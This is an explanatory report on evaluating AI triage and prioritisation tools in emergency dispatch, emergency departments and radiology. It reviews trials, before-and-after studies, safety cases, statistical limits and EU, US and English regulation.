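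The trial does not establish that the dispatchers should have followed the model. The model prioritised patients with breathing difficulty, infection or fever, and elderly patients with general complaints, more often than the dispatchers did. NEWS2 gives points for fast breathing, low oxygen and fever, so those choices score well on it. A dispatcher who put a patient with a suspected heart attack first could be right even if that patient's vital signs were normal. The trial cannot show how often this happened.

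The confidence colours contained useful information that dispatchers did not use. The patient the model ranked first had the highest NEWS2 score in 78.5% of situations when the model was confident, compared with 67.4% when it was not. But dispatchers followed it almost as often when it was not confident (80.3% of situations) as when it was (81.7%). Perhaps they took red and orange as degrees of urgency, or never learned how much the colours mattered. The researchers estimate that 71.8% of decisions would have been correct if dispatchers had followed the model only when it was confident and used their own judgement otherwise. This is almost as good as following the model every time, and it would leave about half of the decisions to the dispatchers.

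Spangler and colleagues found no clear change in compliance over time, but their data do not rule out a substantial decline. Their best estimate was a 2% monthly fall in the odds of following the model (p = 0.07). Over 46 months, that would reduce compliance from, say, 86% to about 71%. Dispatchers in the control group did not improve during the trial, so working with the model did not seem to teach them to choose better without it.

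### How fragile is the result?

The p-value for the main result was 0.047, just below the usual limit of 0.05. It depends partly on how the researchers filled in missing vital signs. After they had added hospital readings, each vital sign was still missing for 4% to 5% of patients. They estimated the missing values ten times, using a method that relies on random numbers, and pooled the results. They report that changing only the starting point for the random numbers can change whether the result is significant. The interval, which runs from no benefit to a considerable one, is therefore a better guide than the p-value.

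The trial also stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. The researchers had written the main analysis before extracting the outcomes, so they probably did not stop because they liked the result. Stopping early for the thesis makes the estimate less precise but shouldn't bias it.

The uneven groups are more of a concern. The software initially assigned 969 situations to the AI group and 876 to the control group, and an even random split would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time. Dispatchers may have pressed the button again when they did not get the AI's advice. The researchers had expected this and programmed the software to keep the same patients in the same group. They also excluded 350 assignments in which no ambulance went out before the next comparison, 200 of which had first gone to the control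 group. Age, sex and average NEWS2 were similar in the remaining groups, which suggests any resulting bias was small.

A further 250 situations dropped out because a patient declined to take part after receiving a letter about the study. Dispatchers also chose which situations to enter. During the trial, 12,650 eligible patients waited more than 30 minutes, a sign of a shortage, but dispatchers entered only 4,207. The results may not apply to situations that dispatchers left out because they considered them too complicated or were too busy.

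The researchers point out that the gain of 5.8 points was close to the 5.0 points they had forecast from their pilot data (65.3% to 70.3%). But the forecast assumed that dispatchers would always follow the model. On the same assumption, the gain in the trial would have been 9.7 points (62.5% to 72.2%). The close match is partly a coincidence, because the model beat the dispatchers by more than expected and they lost part of that advantage by overruling it.

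The model achieved this with AUCs of only 0.583 to 0.746 for its outcomes, far lower than those of many models that hospitals have never tried. A model with modest AUCs can help when staff are about to make a hard decision anyway.

### The Danish cardiac arrest trial

Recent reviews had found only one earlier randomised trial of machine learning in emergency dispatch. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. Every second, it updated the estimated probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability passed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it.

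The researchers analysed 654 calls in which the model had suspected a cardiac arrest and a national registry later confirmed one. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. The alert appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, on average. Dispatchers in the alert group missed 22 arrests, all of which had triggered an alert.

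Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not act on the alerts, and regret not training the dispatchers more. The dispatchers had some reason for caution, because more than four in five alerts were false and acting on one meant sending an ambulance and a car with a doctor. Following the marker in MADLAD required no extra resources, because the available ambulance was going to one of the waiting patients anyway.

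The trial also had little room to show a benefit. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, based on how far the model had outperformed dispatchers in earlier calls. But dispatchers without the alert missed only 9.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have fallen short of that difference. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better with the alert, which rules out a large benefit but leaves room for a smaller one that would still be useful.

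Two other problems may have hidden a small effect. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and improved in the control group too. The server was also too small for the workload, and the model missed a quarter of all calls because of outages. The researchers extended the trial to make up for this, but in daily use those callers would have had no help from the model.

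### TriageGO before and after

TriageGO, the commercial version of the tree-based triage model by Levin and colleagues, was tested in the largest before-and-after study of AI triage in emergency departments. It suggests level 1 or 2 when the predicted risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high, and otherwise suggests level 3, 4 or 5 based on the risk of admission. The nurse sees the suggestion within seconds, with a plain-language explanation, and can choose another level.

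Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of artificial intelligence–based triage decision support on emergency department care*, compared 174,648 visits to three American emergency departments in the 180 days before and after each introduced an AI triage tool. Nurses rated 78.8% of the patients who needed critical care as high acuity before and 83.1% after, so the share they rated too low fell by about a fifth. The ratings did not change for patients who needed emergency surgery.

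Nurses could have achieved the first result simply by rating more patients as urgent, but they did not. Levin (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, gives the numbers at each level in the same departments:

| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The shares for levels 1 and 2 are what remains after subtracting the shares for the other levels from 100%. Nurses put a smaller share of patients in the top levels but identified more of the critically ill, which suggests that they were better at distinguishing these patients from others. They also assigned many more patients to levels 4 and 5, where a fast track could treat them.

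The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Adjustment is difficult because the departments introduced it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The 180 days before the first department introduced it would have begun in November 2020, during the pandemic, when many people were still avoiding hospitals. For both the first and last departments, the study compared a period that included winter with one that included summer, so having fewer patients with flu could also have shortened stays.

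#### Agreement with the AI

Taylor and colleagues also found that the nurses who most often agreed with the AI did better than the AI alone. Skilled nurses will agree with a good model more often even if they never see its output, because both are usually right, so this finding does not show that other nurses would improve by agreeing more.

Suppose the AI correctly decides whether a patient is urgent 80% of the time. Nurse A is right 90% of the time and nurse B 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Nurse A will agree with the AI in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and nurse B in 56%, even if neither looks at its suggestions. Nurse A agrees more often because of greater accuracy, not the AI's influence. If both always followed the AI, nurse B's accuracy would rise from 60% to 80%, but nurse A's would fall from 90% to 80%.

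Quieter shifts or simpler cases might lead nurses both to agree with the AI more and to make fewer mistakes. To find out whether agreement helps, researchers would have to hide the AI's suggestion at random, as in MADLAD, and see whether the same nurses do worse without it.

#### The financial estimate

Levin's team estimated what the change was worth to the hospitals. Visits rose by 9.6% and revenue by $15.4 million. The team calculated costs in two ways:

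- From a hospital manager's point of view, most costs are fixed, because a department has to keep staff and rooms ready whether patients come or not. Costs then rose by only $2.9 million, and the operating margin grew by $12.6 million.
- From a public policy point of view, costs rose in line with revenue. They then went up by $14.5 million, and the margin grew by $0.9 million.

The estimated gain therefore differs about fourteenfold between the two methods. If a tool makes patient flow in a crowded department 5% more efficient, the hospital would break even at a price of $66.02 a visit by the first method and $4.69 by the second.

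Both estimates attribute all the extra visits to the tool, which seems too generous. In Levin's own model of a crowded department, a 5% shorter stay makes room for about 5% more patients, which would explain only about half of the growth. The rest must have another cause, perhaps patients returning after the pandemic. The team also estimated costs from an assumed profit margin of 5.8% rather than measuring them.

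Danaher, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells TriageGO, funded the economic study. Levin works for another Danaher subsidiary and, like one of the other researchers, is entitled to royalties from the technology. The clinical study also had industry funding. These interests are a good reason to want a randomised trial by people with no stake in the product, though they don't make the results wrong.

### A Turkish comparison of three triage systems

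*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) covers 18,000 adults who came to the emergency department of a public hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in late 2024. Nurses triaged 6,000 with the Emergency Severity Index, 6,000 with the Manchester system and 6,000 with Infermedica, a commercial AI tool that asks about symptoms.

| | Infermedica | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester |
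|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15.0 min | 25.1 min | 34.9 min |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients in the "poor" risk group | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Average satisfaction (out of 10) | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system. There are several reasons to doubt so large an effect, which few other changes in emergency medicine would match.

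It is unclear whether this was a randomised trial. The paper describes random allocation but repeatedly calls the study observational, and it lists the inability to establish causes as a limitation. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit, and waived consent because the study involved no intervention beyond standard care. But none of the three groups received the hospital's standard care, which was a three-colour system.

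The groups also do not look randomly allocated. The hospital classified patients as "good", "moderate" or "poor" risk by their vital signs and symptoms on arrival, using the same definitions for all three triage systems. Random allocation should have made the groups almost equal, but the Manchester group had twice as many poor-risk patients. Either the Manchester patients were sicker on arrival, which could explain why more of them died, or the triage system influenced the risk classification, which would then not be a fair basis for comparison. The study also excluded patients with unstable vital signs, although a severely abnormal vital sign was one of the criteria for the "poor" group.

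Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Two doctors checked 300 cases from each group for triage errors, but the results table gives 57, 130 and 162 errors among 6,000 patients in each group. The reported error rate of 2.17% for the Emergency Severity Index would mean 6.5 errors in 300 cases, which is impossible. With samples of 300, the difference between about 3 errors and about 8 could easily be due to chance, although the paper gives a p-value below 0.001.

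The satisfaction scores are even stranger. Only 12,800 patients answered the survey, but the table gives scores for all 18,000. Scores ranged from 8 to 10 in the Infermedica group and from 6 to 8 in the Manchester group. If patients gave whole numbers, the reported standard deviations mean that each group's answers were spread almost evenly over three scores, which rarely happens with real patients. Other researchers would need to examine the raw data before anyone relied on these results.

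Boğa acknowledges that the study had no sample size calculation and no correction for testing many outcomes, and that staff may have been more enthusiastic about the new AI tool. These limitations are ordinary, but the imbalance between the groups and the impossible error counts are more serious, and a larger sample would not fix them.

### Does flagging a head scan get it read sooner?

Researchers have tested live prioritisation most often on head scans, mostly with software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, let software upgrade routine scans to urgent for three months at Geisinger, an American health system. The median time to a report was 19 minutes for upgraded scans and 512 minutes for routine ones, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging*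 (2024). The difference was so large because routine scans typically waited more than eight hours.

Flagging scans tends to save less time, or none, when the queue is short. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* compared flagged and unflagged scans at an academic hospital. For outpatients, the median delay before a radiologist opened the scan was 35 minutes with a flag and 326 without, although only 39 outpatient scans had a flag. For emergency patients, whose scans radiologists were already opening quickly, the median was 14 minutes with a flag and 16 without, which was not a significant difference.

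How the software delivers its result also matters. Bhalla and O'Connor (2021), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, comment on a study in which a busy American practice tried three methods in turn. Neither a pop-up on a side monitor nor a mark beside the scan in the reading list shortened waits. When the practice used the software's flags to reorder the list, flagged scans waited 12.0 minutes and unflagged ones 15.5, after adjustment for the length of the queue.

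This may explain the negative result that Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) report in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*. They studied 9,954 head scans at one American centre, first without AI and then with pop-up alerts for suspected bleeds. Reports on scans with bleeding took 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 with it. Radiologists were already 99.5% accurate without AI. With it, they were no more accurate and wrongly reported bleeding slightly more often.

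The strongest evidence that flags can work comes from a trial in Rochester, New York. Wismüller and Stockmaster (2020), in *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time*, used software to check 620 scans over 14 days. The software flagged 122 for suspected bleeding, and a random process hid about half of those flags. Radiologists could not tell which scans were in the control group, because a scan might also have no flag if the software had cleared it or had never analysed it.

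Reports took 73 minutes on average with a flag and 132 without, but the times varied widely, which makes the 59-minute difference less certain. The researchers tested only whether flags made reporting faster, and a test that also allowed for slower reporting would give a p-value of about 0.06. *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)* (2022) describes a longer trial of 1,936 scans that also hid flags at random. Aidoc, which makes the software, reports averages of 52 minutes with a flag and 82 without for that trial.

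Other before-and-after studies found modest time savings. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* cites a study by Davis and colleagues in which reports arrived 8 minutes sooner and patients' stays were 46 minutes shorter. Getting reports 8 minutes sooner is unlikely to shorten stays by 46 minutes, so something else in the department had probably changed. *AI Head CT Triaging Cuts ER Delays* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a University of Washington study of more than 20,000 emergency visits in which reporting time fell from 214 to 201 minutes.

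| Study | Comparison | Minutes without AI or flag | Minutes with AI or flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbabshirani and colleagues | Upgraded and routine scans | 512 (median) | 19 (median) |
| *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, emergency scans | Flagged and unflagged scans | 16 (median) | 14 (median) |
| Practice discussed by Bhalla and O'Connor | Flagged and unflagged scans, reordered list | 15.5 | 12.0 |
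| Wismüller and Stockmaster | Randomised | 132 | 73 |
| Longer Rochester trial (Aidoc) | Randomised | 82 | 52 |
| Savage and colleagues | Before and after | 147.1 | 149.9 |
| Davis and colleagues | Before and after | 67 | 59 |
| University of Washington (Yesil) | Before and after | 214 | 201 |

Some of these studies timed the first opening of the scan and others the finished report, so the rows are not directly comparable.

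Comparing flagged with unflagged scans can be misleading even when both come from the same period. Yesil reports that patients with a positive AI result reached a hospital bed after a median of 423.5 minutes, compared with 523.0 for those with a negative result, and attributes the difference to faster reading. But a hospital would move a patient with a brain bleed to a bed quickly even without AI.

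Shorter reporting times also do not show that patients recover better. Sheba Medical Center in Israel compared the year before it introduced AI software for detecting intracranial haemorrhage with the year after, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives* (2021) reports that deaths, readmissions and disability fell. The headline is stronger than this design can support, because surgery, intensive care or the mix of patients may also have changed over the two years.

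The queue equations predict that unflagged scans will wait longer, including those with bleeds the software missed. The 2024 review found two studies in which AI sorted scans before radiologists read them, and neither measured this delay. In the University of Washington study, the software missed about one bleed in five, so the delay could affect many patients.

### What each design can establish

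Randomisation protects against changes over time, since both groups go through the same seasons, staff shortages and software updates. But when both groups wait in the same queue, prioritising one can delay the other. In Rochester, flagged scans could overtake scans whose flags were hidden, so the control scans probably waited longer than they would have in a hospital without AI. Part of the 59-minute difference may therefore be extra delay in the control group. If the average would have been 125 minutes with all flags hidden, for example, the benefit would be 52 minutes and the other 7 would be extra delay.

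MADLAD largely avoided this by randomising whole situations, so the patients competing for an ambulance were always in the same group. A hospital could do the same with its reading list by showing the flags on randomly chosen days and hiding them on others. It could then compare the waits of all patients, including those the software missed. Some backlog would carry over to the next day, but researchers could leave the first hours of each day out of the analysis.

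In a before-and-after study, everyone in the queue is under the same system, so the study can measure total waiting time and crowding. It can also include staff who would never volunteer for a trial. However, researchers have to guess what would have happened without the AI. Comparison with a similar hospital that did not introduce it makes this easier. If the median stay falls by 19 minutes at the hospital with AI and by 12 at the other over the same months, researchers can attribute about 7 minutes of the fall to the AI. Introducing the tool at several sites in random order is even better, because no single season or event then coincides with every launch.

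Neither randomised trials nor before-and-after studies have yet shown whether AI prioritisation saves lives. If 1% of waiting patients die and better ordering would prevent one in ten of those deaths, a randomised trial would need about 150,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The MADLAD trial analysed 2,764 patients in nearly four years. A before-and-after study can include enough patients by using routine records, but one bad flu season could change the death rate by more than the AI does.

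## Deciding whether a system is safe enough to use

Each kind of test can detect different failures, so no single result can show that a triage system is safe. A model that ranked past patients well may receive live data too late, and nurses who caught planted errors in a simulation may stop looking for errors after six months of good advice. A hospital therefore first lists the ways the system could harm patients, then checks whether the tests would have revealed each one.

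### Hazards of highlighting the next patient

Suppose a system highlights one patient in an emergency waiting room to see next, but the nurse can choose someone else. A hazard is anything about the system's use that could lead to harm.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Safeguard | Test that gives evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong patient goes first | The developers trained the model to predict admission, not urgency | The software highlights nobody when the top scores are close | Ranking of past queues, then a randomised live trial |
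| The software treats missing data as normal | It fills a missing oxygen reading with a typical value | The patient keeps their place and the software asks for a reading | Deleting single readings from past records |
| A sick patient stays at the back | New arrivals with higher scores keep overtaking a patient whom the model underrates | A nurse reassesses anyone who has waited an hour | Queue simulation, then records of the longest waits in live use |
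| The advice arrives late | The data feed is slow or the server fails | The highlight disappears if its data are more than ten minutes old | Silent trial |
| Staff stop checking | Months of mostly good advice | Nurses sometimes choose before they see the highlight | Simulated cases with planted errors, then regular checks in live use |

A safeguard can create a new hazard, so the hospital has to test the safeguards too. For example, reassessing everyone who has waited an hour takes a nurse away from new arrivals just when the department is most crowded.

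Some hazards come from changes made to accommodate the AI, and a hazard list that covers only the algorithm would miss them. Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, evaluated a tool that suggests how urgently British family doctors should deal with patients' online requests. To prepare for the tool, practices replaced eight time-based labels, such as "24-hour", with "urgent", "soon" and "routine". The developer had matched the old labels to the new ones, so the share of patients at each level of urgency should have stayed about the same, but it shifted significantly even without any influence from the algorithm.

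The tool also had two useful safeguards. It made no suggestion when a patient's answers contained too little clear information, and its search of the patient's free text could raise the urgency but not lower it.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It divides a broad claim, such as "patients with emergencies will wait no longer than they do now", into smaller claims that someone can check. The part that deals with missing data might look like this:

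- Claim: a missing vital sign does not move a patient down the order.
- Argument: the software gives no score without a pulse, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, and asks the nurse for whichever is missing.
- Evidence: researchers deleted these readings one at a time from 5,000 past records, and no patient lost a place. In a silent trial, the software noticed every real gap.
- Assumption: nurses enter each reading in the right field.
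- Remaining doubt: nurses may take "no score" to mean "no danger".

Setting out the argument makes it easy to see what evidence is missing. Both tests examined the software, but the remaining doubt is about nurses, so the hospital needs a test with nurses before it can accept the claim.

Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, argue that safety depends on how people use a technology and is not a property of the technology itself. They say good accuracy is necessary, but an overall figure can hide failures in patients who have several illnesses or belong to groups that are rare in the training data. They also point out that hospitals can already identify many deteriorating patients, but staff do not always act on the warnings, in which case a more accurate warning would not make the patient safer.

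A safety case applies to one version of a system in one setting, so a hospital has to review it when the developer retrains the model or the department changes its workflow. A hospital can also approve a system with conditions. For example, it might allow the highlight only when a senior nurse is on duty, or turn it off for child patients until there is enough evidence about them.

### Setting limits before the test

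Researchers who choose the pass mark after seeing the results can easily choose one that the system passes. A hospital can instead decide in advance the largest increase in under-triage it would accept in return for other benefits, such as shorter waits. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin, and the system passes if the whole confidence interval for the change in under-triage lies below it.

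Suppose nurses alone under-triage 500 of 1,500 critical patients (33.3%), and nurses with the AI under-triage 510 of another 1,500 (34.0%). The rate is 0.7 percentage points higher with the AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points lower to 4.0 points higher. The supplier could truthfully report no significant difference. But if the hospital was willing to accept an increase of at most 3 points, the system fails, because the true increase could be larger than that. It would pass if the margin were 5 points.

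The margin is easier to judge as a number of patients. If 3% of patients are critical, as in the Californian data, a department with 100,000 visits a year sees 3,000 critical patients. A margin of 5 points then allows up to 150 more of them to be under-triaged each year, and a margin of 3 points allows up to 90. Either seems hard to justify unless the AI brings a large benefit elsewhere. A hospital that expects no other benefit should require the AI to reduce under-triage.

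A narrower margin requires a larger study. If the AI makes no difference to under-triage, a study needs about 1,400 critical patients in each group to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 percentage points, and about 3,900 with a margin of 3. At the Californian rate of about 3 critical patients per 100 visits, each group would need about 47,000 visits for the wider margin and 130,000 for the narrower one.

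A series of updates can exceed the limit even if each update stays within it. If each of five new versions is allowed to be 1 point worse than the one before, the fifth could be 5 points worse than the original. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

Patient groups need their own limits because an average can improve while one group does worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 critical patients need an interpreter. After the hospital introduces the AI, total under-triage falls from 333 patients to 300. Among the 900 who don't need an interpreter, it falls from 300 to 255, but among the 100 who do, it rises from 33 to 45.

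Small groups also make such harm hard to prove. With 100 patients who need an interpreter before the change and 100 after it, the confidence interval for the 12-point rise runs from an improvement of about 1 point to a worsening of 25 points. Researchers would have to combine data from several hospitals or deliberately include more of these patients. Tests in which researchers change one detail in a patient's record can help them decide which groups to study first. Such tests have already raised concerns about frequent visitors and people with a psychiatric history.

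### What zero missed emergencies can prove

A supplier may report that its system missed none of 300 urgent cases. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system misses none of 300 urgent cases, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 0.99%, so it could still be missing about one emergency in every 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 urgent cases without a miss, and more if the system misses any.

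| Misses in the test | Urgent cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,290 |

If 3% of patients are critical, collecting 3,000 critical cases takes about 100,000 visits. A department that sees 200 patients a day would need about 500 days, and the count would have to restart if the developer retrained the model in that time.

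A good system can also fail such a test. If the true miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss is 22%. A good system is more likely to pass a larger test that allows a few misses.

The formula is valid only if the cases are independent and resemble the patients the hospital will treat. Three hundred variations on four written cases provide much less information than 300 different patients. Researchers also have to find the misses, including patients who went home and later died or went to another hospital.

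A limit of 0.1% is unrealistic for under-triage as a whole, since nurses in the Californian study rated about a third of critical patients as less urgent. It suits narrow technical failures better, such as a score that ignores a missing oxygen reading. Developers can test for these failures in an afternoon by running 3,000 records through the software, but testing whether nurses still check the highlight takes longer.

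### What the law requires

The main rules in the European Union, the United States and England determine which systems need formal scrutiny, but they set no maximum rate of missed emergencies. They leave much of the judgement about acceptable risk to suppliers, hospitals and regulators.

#### European Union

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III, including classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for ambulances, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Hospitals may use high-risk systems, but suppliers must assess and reduce the risks, check for bias and make human oversight possible.

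The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software that prioritises patients in an emergency department, for example, as high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment or diagnosis. Software that marks a waiting emergency call as life-threatening is also high-risk, although a person decides what to do. A tool that only transcribes calls is not high-risk, and neither is one that estimates healing times to help a hospital manage its beds.

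The intended purpose therefore matters more than the type of model. A model that predicts admission, like the one at Mount Sinai, might fall outside the high-risk category if a hospital used it only to plan bed capacity, but not if the hospital used it to order the patient queue. The European Commission also says that a supplier cannot avoid the category just by requiring a person to approve the output.

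The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission explains that this later date covers products that need an outside body to assess them, which can include medical devices. Many triage models predict deterioration and may well count as medical devices. If they do, the later date could apply to them, and medical device law already applies.

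Systems on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

#### United States

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance of 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

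1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for that review. Its examples of regulated software include sepsis alarms, alerts based on hourly oxygen and pulse readings, and a stroke algorithm that recommends whether to transfer a patient. Software that highlights which patient to see next is not among the examples but would probably fail for the same reason. The guidance describes how the agency intends to apply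 the law, but it is not legally binding.

Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved time pressure from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still did not define "time critical". One pair of examples hints at the meaning. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts future heart problems from routine data, but does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event within 24 hours.

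Software that prioritises scans fails the first condition because it analyses images. The FDA (2020) placed it in class II, the middle of three risk classes, with special controls. FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* reproduces the rule, which requires a summary of performance tests. The summary must cover the software's accuracy, the uncertainty in the results, and how the results differ by factors such as disease stage and scanner. It must also cover how well the software works for triage, for example whether radiologists review prioritised images sooner. A hospital should also ask how long unflagged patients wait.

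These requirements may loosen. According to the American College of Radiology, a manufacturer petitioned the FDA in October 2025 for a partial exemption from premarket notification for several kinds of radiology AI, including triage software. Premarket notification requires a company to show the agency that a new device is comparable to one already on the market.

#### England

The National Health Service (NHS) has two clinical risk standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use the software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements, suppliers provide a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log that records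 each hazard from discovery to monitoring in use.

The hospital then makes its own assessment. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells adopters to check that the developer has met DCB0129, assess the risks of using the product locally and show that they are managing those risks. It also tells them not to adopt technology that falls short. This division of responsibility suits triage because a supplier cannot know how many nurses will be on duty or how often a hospital's network fails.

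The standards have less legal force than their wording suggests. The same NHS guidance calls them legally required, but NHS England says health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Changes to the law now allow future versions to require full compliance, including by software suppliers. In focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers supported mandatory standards but said the current ones do not cover AI adequately and are too weakly enforced. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

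### Is the power to override a safeguard?

Clinicians can notice things that a model cannot, so their freedom to overrule it ought to protect patients. Doctors also have long experience of making urgent decisions, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out. It adds that the FDA cites only one paper to support its concern about automation bias, published by an aerospace institute in 2004.

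The FDA argues that urgency makes automation bias worse because clinicians have no time to consider other information. Cooley is right that one old paper is weak evidence for this claim. Later experiments with planted errors show that the bias occurs in medicine, but they did not test whether time pressure increases it.

Habli and colleagues object that developers often provide the override by adding a clinician at the end of a process designed around the AI. The clinician must then either check every case, which repeats much of the work the AI was meant to save, or trust the AI and give up some control. If something goes wrong, the clinician may still take the blame. Screen design can add to the problem. In the tool Wilson and colleagues studied, staff could approve all three parts of a suggestion with one click but had to change each part separately.

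Overrides can also spoil good advice, as the Swedish ambulance trial suggested.

A safety case should credit nurses' overrides with only as much protection as tests have shown. Suppose nurses correct 24 of 30 dangerous rankings in a simulation, or 80%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 61%. If the model produces 50 dangerous rankings in 10,000 queues, about 10 would remain uncorrected at the measured rate and 19 at the lower one. A cautious hospital would plan for 19, and perhaps more, because nurses who know they are being watched in a simulation may correct more errors than they would in practice.

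Another option is to divide the cases between clinicians and the AI, as CoMatch does. Habli and colleagues point out that this gives clinicians a clear role, but the AI then has to meet the safety limit alone in the cases it handles.

### Does waiting for trials cost lives?

Supporters of faster adoption can point out that current triage is far from safe, and that if a tool would prevent deaths, patients die while regulators and researchers wait for proof. Speed is also a US policy aim. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) reports that the FDA's January changes let more digital health products enter the market without prior review, partly so that they arrive sooner.

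The argument that delay leads to deaths depends on the tool working. Good early results are weak evidence of that, as experience with the Copenhagen cardiac arrest model and the Toronto kidney model showed. AI prioritisation has not yet been shown to save lives, so nobody can calculate how many people die because of a delay.

The imaginary tool described earlier would prevent one death per 1,000 waiting patients, and a trial would need about 300,000 patients to detect that effect. A single department with 70,000 patients a year would take more than four years to recruit them, but 20 such departments would take about 11 weeks. If the tool works, it would have prevented about 150 deaths among the half of the patients who do not get it. If the tool instead causes one extra death per 1,000 patients and all 20 departments adopt it without a trial, about 1,400 more people will die in a year, and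 ordinary variation in death rates could hide the increase.

Real trials would be slower, because randomising whole days or departments requires more patients and preparation could take longer than recruitment. But when a health service cannot give every hospital a tool at once, it can choose the order at random and, without adding to the delay, compare hospitals that have the tool with those still waiting for it.
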